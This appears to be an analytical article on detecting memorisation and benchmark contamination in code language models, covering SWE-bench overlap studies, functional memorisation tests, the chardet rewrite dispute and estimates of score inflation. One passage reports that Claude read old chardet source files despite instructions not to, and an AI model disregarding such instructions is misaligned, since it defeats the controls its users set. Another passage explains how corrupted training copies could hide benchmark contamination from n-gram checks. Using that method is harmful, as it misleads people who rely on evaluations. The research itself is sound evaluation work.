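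The comparison covered the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 200 tasks from the rest of SWE-bench, 217 from newer issues in the same repositories, and 245 from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. It also included 39 Python refactoring tasks from RefactorBench and an internal benchmark of 75 C# tasks. The table gives average overlap in percent.

| Model | Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues, same repositories | Other Python projects | RefactorBench | C# |
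|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9 | 28.7 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 16.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.6 | 26.2 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.5 | 16.4 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
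| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| o3-mini | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 9.8 |

Claude 4 Opus's overlap on Verified was nearly twice its overlap on newer issues from the same repositories, and 2.5 times its overlap on other Python projects. All eight models had higher overlap on Verified than on either control. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks in Verified and are also biased towards the 12 repositories from which SWE-bench takes its tasks.

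The evidence for the first of these conclusions is weaker than for the second. The rest of SWE-bench comes from the same repositories as Verified, but fewer people use it, so higher overlap on Verified might mean that models had seen its tasks more often. The gap between the two sets is 6.2 percentage points for Claude 4 Opus, 1.4 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for o3-mini. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages. If overlap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin on each gap is about ±5 points, and only Claude 4 Opus's gap would be clearly above zero.

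The C# results show why a control should be in the same language as the benchmark. o3-mini scored 9.8% on C# and no more than 3.6% on anything else, so using C# as the baseline would give a negative estimate of how much of SWE-bench it had memorised. The reason may be that C# has more routine 5-grams than Python.

### Whether the control tasks were comparable

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that switching from an older benchmark to a newer one also changes the tasks, so a difference in scores doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. A difference in overlap could also come from the change in tasks.

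Liang and colleagues checked whether some of their sets were similar. Repositories in Verified and the C# set average similar numbers of source files (764 and 717), and their issue descriptions average similar lengths (451 and 586 tokens). RefactorBench has larger repositories, and its instructions average only 15 tokens. But these figures are mostly relevant to how hard it is to find the right file, and the comparison omits the two most useful controls, the newer issues and the other Python projects.

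The paper does not compare function length across the sets. Short functions match more easily, so if Verified contained shorter ones, its overlap would be higher even without memorisation. The sets are also not matched for difficulty. Human reviewers screened the tasks in Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, and a clear bug report makes it easier to write the same code as the developers.

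Liang and colleagues partly checked for hints in the issue text in a separate test, which asked models to name a faulty file given only the issue and the repository's name. The correct path appeared in 27.0% of issues in Verified, 26.3% of newer issues and 25.7% of issues from the other Python projects, so this kind of hint was about equally common in all three sets. When they left out issues that contained paths or import statements, OpenAI's o3 still named a correct file for 70% of the Verified issues, compared with 50% of the newer ones and 47% of those from other projects.

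How well a model can rebuild a function also depends on other hints. A bug report may quote the faulty code or propose a repair, and the paper does not compare how often reports do so in each set. Liang and colleagues write that the models worked without the function's signature, but the prompt gives the function's name, and calls elsewhere in the file may reveal its arguments.

Every model received the same tasks, so comparing models gives a rough idea of how much these differences could matter. GPT-4.1 scored 1.36 times as high on Verified as on newer issues. If that increase came entirely from easier tasks rather than recall, and easier tasks helped Claude 4 Opus by the same factor, its score would rise from 18.2% on newer issues to 24.8% on Verified. It actually scored 34.9%, about 10 points higher. Those 10 points would underestimate the effect of memory if GPT-4.1 also recalled some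 of the code, and overestimate it if stronger models benefit more from clear bug reports. Still, differences between the tasks probably don't account for the whole gap.

The gap between Verified and the newer issues may also understate how much the models memorised, because memorisation could raise overlap on the newer issues too. Most of these issues postdate the collection of SWE-bench, which came out in October 2023, but Claude 4 Opus came out in May 2025 and could have trained on many of the fixes. A new issue may also concern an old function. If someone reports a bug in 2024 in a function from 2015, the fix may change only two lines, and a model that memorised the old function would still match most of the new one.

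Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, show how a mismatch between tasks can exaggerate a gap. They asked two Claude models to name the files that a fix would change, first from the issue text alone and then with a list of the repository's files. Their controls were 500 issues from five other popular Python projects in the BeetleBox dataset, and newer issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds tasks continuously. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

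| Tasks | All correct files, issue only | At least one, issue only | At least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

The model did more than five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox when it had to name every correct file, but only 1.7 times as well when one correct file was enough. The likely reason is that most fixes in Verified change a single file, as Cuadron and Gupta found when they measured several benchmarks, so naming every file is hardly more difficult than naming one. Fixes in BeetleBox evidently tend to involve more files. Much of the fivefold gap therefore comes from the number of files each fix changes.

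The last column shows that, given the list of files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the issues from January 2025 than on Verified. If its advantage on Verified had come from remembering the answers to particular tasks, the list should not have removed it. Knowing the layout of the 12 repositories would explain the pattern better, since the list gives the model the same knowledge of any repository. Prathifkumar and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that the models have seen the tasks themselves. The evidence is mixed, because the January set has only 109 issues and the model still did worse on the September set and on BeetleBox.

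### The buggy version as a control

Comparing the model's code with two versions of the same function avoids most of these problems. Liang and colleagues calculate

Δ₅ = overlap₅(f̂, f_fixed) − overlap₅(f̂, f_buggy),

where f̂ is the function that the model wrote, and overlap₅ is its containment in the corrected or the buggy version. A positive value means that the model's code is closer to the corrected version. Both terms have the same denominator, and the two versions of the function have nearly the same length, so neither length nor the author's style can produce much of a difference.

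The difference between the two scores should be small, because only the n-grams that the fix changes can contribute to it. A function of 60 tokens has fifty-six 5-grams. If the fix replaces one token in the middle, five of them change, so even an exact copy of the corrected version scores 100% against that version and 91% against the buggy one, a difference of only 9 points.

On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's difference was +6.2 points, and the other three Claude models' were between +2.7 and +4.6. Claude 4 Opus's difference was also positive on the rest of SWE-bench (+4.0) and on the other Python projects (+2.3). On the newer issues it was −2.0, meaning that the model's code was closer to the buggy version, as was the code from five of the other seven models.

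Liang and colleagues infer that the models had memorised the older fixes and had not seen the newer ones. A positive difference can also arise without memory, since a capable model may use the issue's description of the problem to work out the same repair as the developers. But the newer issues also describe the problem, so the models should have leaned towards the corrected versions there as well, unless those descriptions are much less helpful.

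However, the models may have memorised this code without seeing the benchmark. Suppose a model was trained on a copy of each repository from a single date. That copy contains the corrected version of every function that developers had already fixed, and the buggy version of every function they fixed later. A model that remembered it would lean towards the correction on old issues and towards the bug on new ones, which matches the signs that Liang and colleagues found. This explanation is plausible because, in the six bug-fixing benchmarks that Wu and colleagues examined, more than half of the fixes were still present in the repositories' later code. Anyone who trains on a recent copy therefore also trains on those fixes.

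Subtracting the differences from the overlap scores gives the overlap with the buggy versions, assuming both averages cover the same functions. For Claude 4 Opus, this is 28.7% on Verified (34.9 − 6.2) and 20.2% on newer issues (18.2 + 2.0). The gap between the two sets is 16.7 points against the corrected versions and 8.5 points against the buggy ones. About half of the gap therefore does not depend on which version the model wrote. That half could arise because the model recalls the older functions better or because they are easier to guess.

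### Exact completions without a control

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could continue a file exactly. They gave each model the code before each passage the developers had changed, without the bug report, and asked it to write what came next. They counted a task as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage word for word. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. It rose with each newer Claude model but stayed between 17.4% and 18.4% for the GPT models.

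Without a bug report, the model can't work out the repair from a description, so this test rules out one explanation for a match other than memorisation. But Liang and colleagues ran it only on Verified, so there is no baseline. Many of the passages are also very short. By Cuadron and Gupta's count, the median fix in Verified adds four lines, and a quarter add two or fewer. A model could complete some of these correctly from the surrounding code alone.

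The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 completed a passage exactly in 17.4% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 12.1%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly twice GPT-4.1's 5-gram overlap. A model can evidently recall a few lines exactly and still have low overlap when it writes a whole function. Running the completion test on the newer issues would show how many of these exact matches to expect just because the code is predictable.

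### Knowing a repository and knowing a benchmark's answers

A model may have memorised a project's code because its training data included that code (repository memorisation). It may also have memorised a particular task, such as an issue with its fix and tests, because the benchmark's data circulated online or someone trained the model on it (task memorisation). A model with only repository memorisation should do about as well on other tasks of the same kind and age from the same project, though perhaps worse on private code. A model with task memorisation may do worse even on the next issue in the same repository.

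To tell whether a model learned code from the repository or from the benchmark, the control has to come from the same repositories and period as the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta repeated their test, in which models continue a block of changed code from its beginning, on other changes that developers had made to the same repositories before the model's training cutoff. The model had about the same opportunity to learn both sets from the repositories, but training on the benchmark itself could help it reproduce only the benchmark changes. The table gives the share of blocks that each model reproduced near-verbatim (a similarity of at least 0.9).

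| Model | Benchmark changes | Other pre-cutoff changes | Difference within repositories (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | +4.0 points (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | +0.6 points (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +2.6 points (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +1.6 points (−0.8 to +4.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 points (−2.1 to +1.7) |
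| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0 points (−1.6 to +1.6) |

The last column compares the two kinds of change within each repository before averaging, so it isn't the first rate minus the second. Fable 5 reproduced the benchmark changes hardly more often than the other changes, which suggests that it remembers the repositories and has no special knowledge of the benchmark. This result is based on only 126 benchmark blocks, of which Fable 5 reproduced 19. The evidence is less clear for the other Claude models, whose differences are all positive. Each of their intervals includes zero, but Opus 5.5's also includes a difference of 10 points, about half of its rate on the benchmark changes.

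One would also expect no benchmark-specific recall here, because Cuadron and Gupta had the task descriptions written in August 2026 and published the benchmark in November, after the release of every model in the table. SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024, so the same comparison could well give a different result there.

Code from after the cutoff shows how often a model would produce a near-verbatim match without having trained on the code. For the GPT, GLM and Kimi models, this rate was at most 1.5%. They reproduced a similarly low share of the benchmark changes, at most 1.7%, so the test gives no sign that they had memorised these repositories. The paper shows the Claude models' post-cutoff rate only in a chart. But the GPT models' low rates on the same blocks suggest that the blocks are hard to guess and that most of Fable 5's 15.1% came from memory.

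The repositories are little known, with a median of 46 GitHub stars and 424 lines of code when a project's first task begins. Current models can therefore recall code from well beyond the popular libraries in Commit0. This makes other obscure projects risky controls unless their code was written after the training cutoff.

A model may have memorised a benchmark's answers even when tests find only repository memorisation, because the repository contains the answers. Fable 5 could recite about one in seven of the benchmark's changes, although it could recite other changes just as well. Cuadron and Gupta found no clear sign that models passed more often on the repositories they had memorised, but the intervals for the difference include a moderate benefit. They run from −17.6 to +7.9 points for Opus 5.5, which had memorised 56 repositories, and from −24.4 to +10.5 for Fable 5, which had memorised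 19.

Cuadron and Gupta also compared pass rates using the code each model wrote while working on the tasks. They took the tenth of its changes most similar to the developers' and the tenth least similar. Pass rates differed by between −1.4 and +2.7 points, and every interval included zero. This is somewhat better evidence that copying added little, because easy tasks probably produce both more passes and more similar code, which should have pushed the difference upwards.

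Another way to match difficulty is to keep the tasks and disguise the repository. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved in one attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. Disguising the repository could make even tasks the model hadn't memorised harder, so they repeated the experiment on issues from March 2026, created after the models' release. Pass rates on those issues stayed about the same, although the agents needed more steps.

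This is good evidence that the models relied on something familiar in Verified, but it doesn't show what that was. The importance of names suggests repository memorisation. But the projects behind the new issues may also have been in the training data. If familiarity with a project were all that mattered, disguising those projects should also have hurt performance, unless the models knew them less well. Chen and colleagues' renaming is reversible, so researchers could test this directly by translating the model's code back into the original names and comparing its n-gram overlap with and without the disguise, using the same functions at the same length and difficulty.

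## Memorised logic that n-gram overlap misses

N-gram overlap can miss functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces the behaviour of training code in different text. Control code can't help detect this, because it only helps to interpret the matches that a text comparison finds.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, by Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Meta and Imperial College London, tests for memorised logic by running the code. It also compares each model with an earlier version that was trained less, or not at all, on the functions being tested.

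### Three conditions

Let x be a function from the training data. The target model, which trained on x, receives the function's signature and writes its own version, xₜ. A reference model, which should be as similar as possible but without training on x, writes xᵣ. Meeus and colleagues count x as functionally memorised if all of these hold:

- B(x, xₜ) ≥ 0.8, so the target model's version behaves like the original.
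- BLEU(x, xₜ) < 0.75, so its text is not close to the original.
- B(x, xᵣ) < 0.8, so the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

B is the share of test inputs on which two functions behave identically:

B(x, y) = (1/N) Σ [Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

The sum runs over the N test inputs, and the bracket equals 1 if the two sides match and 0 otherwise. Exec records all of the function's observable behaviour, including its return value, any error, any data it changes and any file it writes. A threshold of 0.8 allows small differences, such as returning zero where the original raises an error.

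The condition on the reference model makes this a form of counterfactual memorisation, in which a model trained on a piece of code reproduces it but a similar model not trained on it does not. Meeus and colleagues measured near-verbatim memorisation the same way. They required the target model's BLEU score to be at least 0.75 and the reference model's to be below 0.75, the threshold Ippolito and colleagues chose.

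### Finding model pairs and running the code

Training a separate model with each function left out would cost far too much, so Meeus and colleagues used open models whose developers had published intermediate versions. For OLMo 3, which comes in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes, the reference is the model at the end of its main training and the target is the same model after a further stage called midtraining. They also used pairs from two older families, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

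The researchers took functions of 10 to 50 lines, in five programming languages, from the data used in the later stage. A language model picked out those with "meaningful logic" that an owner might want to keep private, such as a company's pricing rules. Only 7% to 10% of the candidates qualified. The target and reference models each received the function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do.

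Code from real projects is hard to run in isolation because it depends on other packages, databases and web services. When Meeus and colleagues had a language model write the test inputs and the missing surrounding code, with one chance to correct an error, they got a usable result for only 12.8% of one set of Python functions. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, raised this to 90.2%. The agent designed ten inputs from the original function alone, built stand-ins for whatever was missing, and ran all three versions. A result counted only if the original ran successfully on at least eight of the ten inputs, produced at least two different outcomes, and executed at least 80% of its lines.

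A requirement of two outcomes is easy to meet. If a function returns "valid" for nine of the ten inputs, code that always returns "valid" scores 0.9. The agent is instructed to avoid such weak tests, but the numerical rules alone don't exclude them.

### Commission rates for three cities

One of the Python functions calculates a sales commission from a city and a sales volume. It covers three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, each with its own rates. In Varna the rate is 4.5% for sales up to 500, 7.5% up to 1,000, 10% up to 10,000, and 13% above that. The models received only this line:

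`def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:`

The reference version of OLMo 3 32B wrote a function for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, with one flat rate for each city. The function's output matched the original's on none of the test inputs. The target version named the three Bulgarian cities and used the same sales thresholds and the same four rates for Varna as the original, numbers that even a skilled programmer could not work out from the function signature.

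The original stores each threshold next to its rate and loops through the pairs, while the target's version stores only the rates and picks one with a chain of `if` statements. The target's version also returns zero for an unknown city, where the original raises an error. The two versions behaved the same on 80% of the inputs, but BLEU was only 0.26.

Longer n-grams would have shown even less overlap. With comments and docstrings removed, the longest run the two bodies share is five tokens (`commission_rates = { 'Sofia' :`), so containment is zero with 10-grams or 12-grams.

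### How common functional memorisation was

Across all the languages, 1.0% to 3.4% of the selected functions met the three conditions for OLMo 3 32B, 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7B model, and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. Near-verbatim memorisation affected 0.3% to 1.0%. In these models, memorised logic in new text was at least roughly as common as near-verbatim memorisation. These rates don't apply to code in general, because the filter had removed most ordinary functions.

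A raw count of matches would be misleading. The reference version of OLMo 3 32B already matched the behaviour of 6.3% of the C functions, either because they were easy to guess or because the model had seen similar code earlier.

The C results also suggest that some of the functions counted as memorised may be chance matches. The target matched 8.1% of the C functions, a net gain of 1.8 percentage points over the reference, yet 3.4% count as functionally memorised. The reference must therefore have matched at least 1.6% of the C functions where the target failed. Midtraining may have made the model forget some of these, but small changes to a model can also turn borderline successes into failures, and failures into successes. If that explains the losses, a similar number of gains could have occurred without any memorisation. The commission-rate function is clearly not a chance match, but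 the true rate of functional memorisation for C may be closer to 2% than to 3.4%.

### How little the two tests agree

BLEU missed 92.2% of the functions that execution flagged as counterfactually memorised. Of the functions that BLEU flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original.

The 66.9% includes at least one function that the target model had plainly recalled, so it is not a rate of false alarms. The model reproduced this function, which fetches book ratings from Goodreads, almost exactly, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but wrote a variable name where the original had a secret access key. That one change made the function fail to match on every test input. Other flagged functions shared mostly boilerplate or docstrings with the original. The models wrote their own docstrings in this experiment, and similar docstrings can raise BLEU even when the code differs.

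The 92.2% depends partly on the threshold, because a lower one would catch more functions but also raise more false alarms. Meeus and colleagues measured this trade-off on one set of Python functions. If each method wrongly flags 1% of the functions that behave differently from the original, BLEU detects 29% of those that behave like it. The best alternative, a language model prompted to judge whether two functions do the same thing, detects 68%. It doesn't require running the code, which took two to five minutes per function on average. But only 2% of the functions in this set behaved like the original, so about 42% of the model's flags would still be wrong.

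A text-similarity score can even be higher for code that behaves less like the original. In one Rust example, the target's code behaved exactly like the original and had an edit similarity of 0.52. The reference's code scored 0.58 but didn't match the original's behaviour on any of the inputs, partly because it called outdated library functions.

### One memorised function or many similar ones

Meeus and colleagues searched the midtraining data for near-duplicates, both functions with similar text and functions with similar meaning but different text. They judged meaning with an embedding model, which turns code into a list of numbers that a program can compare. The table gives the average number of near-duplicates for Python functions and OLMo 3 32B.

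| What the target model reproduced | Similar text | Similar meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| The behaviour but not the text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Models tended to recite functions with many textual copies and to reimplement functions with many rewritten versions. The commission-rate function had at least three rewritten versions in the data, all with very similar logic. A model trained on many wordings of the same rule is less likely to reproduce any one of them.

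The model may have learned the behaviour from related functions and not from the one the researchers sampled, which makes it less clear what "memorised" means. Some of the published examples come from popular exercises. A C function that identifies a credit card's brand matches an assignment from Harvard's introductory course CS50, and the Rust function belongs to a 2016 puzzle from the annual contest Advent of Code. The filter's instructions excluded coursework and named Advent of Code, but some of this material evidently got through. The target model reproduced the card function's behaviour on nine of ten inputs with a BLEU score of 0.01, but it could have learned the rules from other students' solutions.

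This distinction may matter little for a benchmark built from a popular library. A model can learn how the library works from ports to other languages, tutorials and competing libraries, which would stay in the training data even if the library's own repository were removed.

### Memory or better programming

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that their reference models are imperfect. Midtraining added far more data than the sampled functions, and some of it may have improved the target's general coding ability. If only the target gets a function right, that could therefore be due to this improvement rather than memorisation. They tried to limit this problem by leaving out any description of the task and choosing functions with distinctive logic.

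These precautions work better for some functions than for others. The commission rates are arbitrary, so programming skill can't explain a model reproducing them. One of the Go examples, however, is a rate limiter, a standard algorithm that decides whether to accept a request based on how much capacity has built up since the last one. The reference model got the logic backwards and the target model got it right, which is about what one would expect from a model that had become better at programming.

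An error in the other direction is also likely, because Stack-Edu, one of the two main sources of functions, was already part of OLMo 3's earlier training. If the reference had memorised a function at that stage and reproduced it, the function would not count as memorised, even if the target had memorised it too.

### Exact output without an exact source

Matching n-grams can also fail when researchers search the training data. Suppose a model writes a passage word for word, and a search finds none of the passage's n-grams in its training data. It would be natural to conclude that the model had worked out the passage for itself. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. (This is a different team from the one that tested groups of agents on Commit0.)

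One study used a broad definition, under which a passage belongs to the training data if the two share even one n-gram. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and collected 50-token passages for which each model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 such passages.

Then they deleted those passages from the data and retrained the models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to about 40% of the passages. When they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even one 5-gram with a passage, the models completed about 1%.

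Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the survivors and found that every one had near-duplicates in the original data that differed just enough to escape the filter. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had arrived at a passage creatively.

Code probably has the same problem. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion experiment on the open model OLMo 2 1B and reports that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. A notice that begins "Copyright 2013" probably has many near-copies with other years, and deleting the 2013 version leaves those in the data. Forks and lightly edited copies of a library would have the same effect.

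Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, which breaks up the n-grams. After brief fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original verbatim. Another method, splitting the text into short overlapping chunks, mostly failed. A dishonest developer could use the successful methods to train a model on a benchmark's answers and still report no n-gram overlap with the benchmark.

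This error affects measures of corpus overlap, whereas measures of output overlap fail to detect functional memorisation. Both problems make memorisation look rarer than it is. For example, the search of The Stack in *VERINA* could have missed a solution with a few tokens changed in every line.

### Low similarity as evidence in the chardet dispute

In 2026 the chardet project offered low textual similarity as proof that its code was independent. chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, published version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten with Claude, under the permissive MIT licence. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Pilgrim objected, arguing that a rewrite by people with "ample exposure" to the original did not free the project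 from its licence.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard replied with results from the plagiarism detector JPlag, which measured an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens. One consists of import lines, another sets up a command-line tool, and the third pairs two unrelated lists of short values.

JPlag's average is less useful than its maximum. The average divides the matches by the combined length of both programs, while the maximum divides them by the length of the shorter one. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, the detection code carried over unchanged and the maximum was 80.05%, but the average was only 3.30% because version 6.0.0 had about 250,000 more lines of generated code. For the rewrite, the maximum is also very low, so Claude almost certainly did not reproduce long stretches of the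 old library from memory.

Claude knew the chardet library well. When Blanchard asked it to describe the library's design without looking anything up, it explained the main components in detail, with some mistakes, such as a wrong formula and several missing parts. Claude also read some of the old source files during the rewrite, despite instructions not to use the old code. Blanchard himself had asked it to read some of them. The longest reading, of a 567-line file, came after Claude had written the detection engine.

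JPlag's result doesn't show whether this knowledge shaped the new code. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low for similarity, yet most people would say it derived from the original. Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is better evidence. The old version ran many detectors in parallel, each with its own state, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages in sequence. A model reproducing the old design in new words would not have made that change. Smaller pieces of knowledge may still have carried over. A second tool found that both versions contain a table of equivalent encodings and count null bytes in a similar way, but Blanchard attributes these similarities to the nature of the problem.

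The legal question is narrower than the question of whether the model relied on memory. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, who sees no basis for requiring the new version of chardet to use that licence, because nobody has identified copyrightable material from earlier versions in it. But a model could avoid copying any protected text and still depend on what it learned from the original. To find out how much Claude's knowledge of chardet contributed, someone would have to give Blanchard's requirements to a similar model that had never trained on the library.

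## When memorisation changes a benchmark score

How much memorisation matters depends on what someone uses the score to argue. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of whole programs, and a third of the programs that pass come largely from memory. A reader might draw any of these conclusions:

- The model can produce this software. Memorisation does no damage here, because the programs exist and pass their tests wherever the code came from. But anyone who only wanted the program could have downloaded the original.
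- The model could produce software it has never seen. Memorisation does damage this claim, because a model cannot recall a program that did not exist during its training. The 60% is too high if the model could not have written some of the memorised programs in any other way.
- The model is better than another model. Memorisation damages this claim only if it helped one model more than the other. If both gained five points, both scores are too high but the gap between them is right.

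A company that wants a model to rewrite its private billing system needs the benchmark score to reflect how well the model handles unseen software, whereas someone reading a leaderboard mostly uses the score to compare models.

### How many points memory could add

Let m be the share of tasks that a model has memorised and q its solve rate on the other tasks. Let d be the number of points by which its solve rate on the memorised tasks is higher. The overall score S is the weighted average of the two rates:

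S = (1 − m) × q + m × (q + d) = q + m × d

A model's benchmark score exceeds its solve rate on unmemorised tasks by m × d, where m is the fraction of tasks it has memorised and d is how much higher its solve rate is on those tasks. If a model has memorised 10% of the tasks and its solve rate on them is 20 percentage points higher, its score is only 2 points higher than its solve rate on the rest.

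E2E-SWE supplies real values if one treats tasks with more than 50% containment as memorised. Ding and colleagues found 25 such tasks out of 186 for Claude Opus 5, whose solve rate was 9.6 points higher on them than on the rest. The excess is 25/186 × 9.6, or about 1.3 points. The table's last column gives the points each model earned on its high-containment tasks. These figures are estimates, because the overlap comes from one run and the overall score from four.

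| Model | m | d | Excess (m × d) | Points earned on these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.4% | +9.6 | +1.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9% | +5.3 | +0.7 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | −0.6 | −0.1 | 10.5 |

Memorisation could have inflated Opus 5's score by at most about 10 points. Judging by its score, it solved about 76% of the 25 tasks, and this limit assumes it could have solved none of those without memory. If it had solved all 25, the limit would be 25/186, or 13.4 points.

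The ranking depends on whether the true figure is nearer 1 point or 10. Opus 5 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied little, scored 61.2%. Opus 5 stays ahead if we subtract 1.3 points from its score but falls behind if we subtract 10.2. For memorisation to explain the whole 6.5-point lead, it would need to have raised Opus 5's solve rate on those 25 tasks by 48 points, from 28% to 76%. That seems unlikely for a model that solved two thirds of the tasks it didn't copy. Memorisation could more easily explain Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only 4.1 points and would require a 25-point effect on Fable 5's 30 high-containment tasks.

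The same arithmetic helps with comparisons over time. Opus 4.8 scored 29.3 points higher than Opus 4.6, which had no high-containment tasks. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed all 24 of Opus 4.8's high-containment tasks, those tasks would account for only 7.3 points of the improvement, so at least 22 points came from other tasks.

These limits apply only to tasks above the 50% threshold. Functional memorisation would mostly leave containment low and raise q instead of d, so memory could contribute more in total than the worst case for the high-containment tasks.

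### Why the difference in solve rates is not the effect of memory

The difference d compares two groups of tasks, and one group may be easier. Let b be the difference in solve rate that would exist without any memorisation, and c the number of points that memory adds to the solve rate on the memorised tasks. Then d = b + c, and the inflation caused by memory is

m × c = m × (d − b).

For Opus 5, the answer depends heavily on b:

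| Difficulty of the memorised tasks | b | c | Inflation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate 20 points lower without memory | −20 | 29.6 | 4.0 points |
| Same solve rate without memory | 0 | 9.6 | 1.3 points |
| Solve rate 9.6 points higher without memory | +9.6 | 0 | none |

It isn't obvious which row is closest to the truth. If models mostly memorise small, easy libraries, b is positive. But large, difficult projects can also be famous and have thousands of copies on the web, which would make b negative. The margin of error on d, about 20 points either way, moves the estimated inflation by another 2.7 points.

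GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the same tasks could be used to estimate b. If its solve rate was also about 9.6 percentage points higher on Opus 5's 25 tasks than on the others, the 25 tasks being easier would be enough to explain the difference.

In an older study, *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) did make this comparison, using open models whose training data is public. They searched that data for code similar to the reference solutions for two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP (500 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). For each solution, they slid a window of the solution's length through the data one character at a time and kept the 500 passages with the highest edit similarity. They then used a plagiarism detector that ignores names to compare the structure of those passages with the solution's. The final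 score, from 0 to 100, was the higher of the two similarities.

The training data of StarCoderBase, a code model with 15.5 billion parameters, contained a match with a score of 100 for 104 MBPP tasks, although the developers had tried to remove MBPP and HumanEval from it by matching strings. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of these tasks and 33.8% of the others. The matched tasks make up 20.8% of the benchmark (m) and the difference in solve rates is 37.4 points (d), so the excess is 7.8 points of an overall score of 41.6%.

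Riddell and colleagues also looked at CodeGen-NL, whose training collection had perfect matches for only two of the 104 tasks. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104 tasks and 21.7% of the others, so the 104 were evidently not easier. If this 10.2-point deficit is a fair estimate of b, memory raised StarCoderBase's solve rate on the matched tasks by about 48 points and its overall score by about 10. These figures are uncertain because CodeGen-NL is a much weaker model, and the gap in difficulty may not be 10 points for StarCoderBase. But the direction of the gap suggests that 7.8 points is an underestimate. The same check is not possible on HumanEval, because the two training collections contained matches for many of the same tasks.

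On MBPP, StarCoderBase solved 72% of the tenth of tasks most similar to its training data and 22% of the tenth least similar. This gap is of limited use for estimating how much memorisation inflates the overall score, because the two groups make up only a fifth of the benchmark and may differ in difficulty.

Contamination also changed the gap between models' scores. On the full MBPP benchmark, StarCoderBase led Pythia-12B by 23.8 points. When Riddell and colleagues removed every task with a similarity score above 80, the lead fell to 13.9 points, although the ranking of the three models they studied stayed the same. However, they removed a different set of tasks for each model, about half of the benchmark for StarCoderBase and a ninth for Pythia. A fairer comparison would drop any task that either model might have memorised and score both on the rest.

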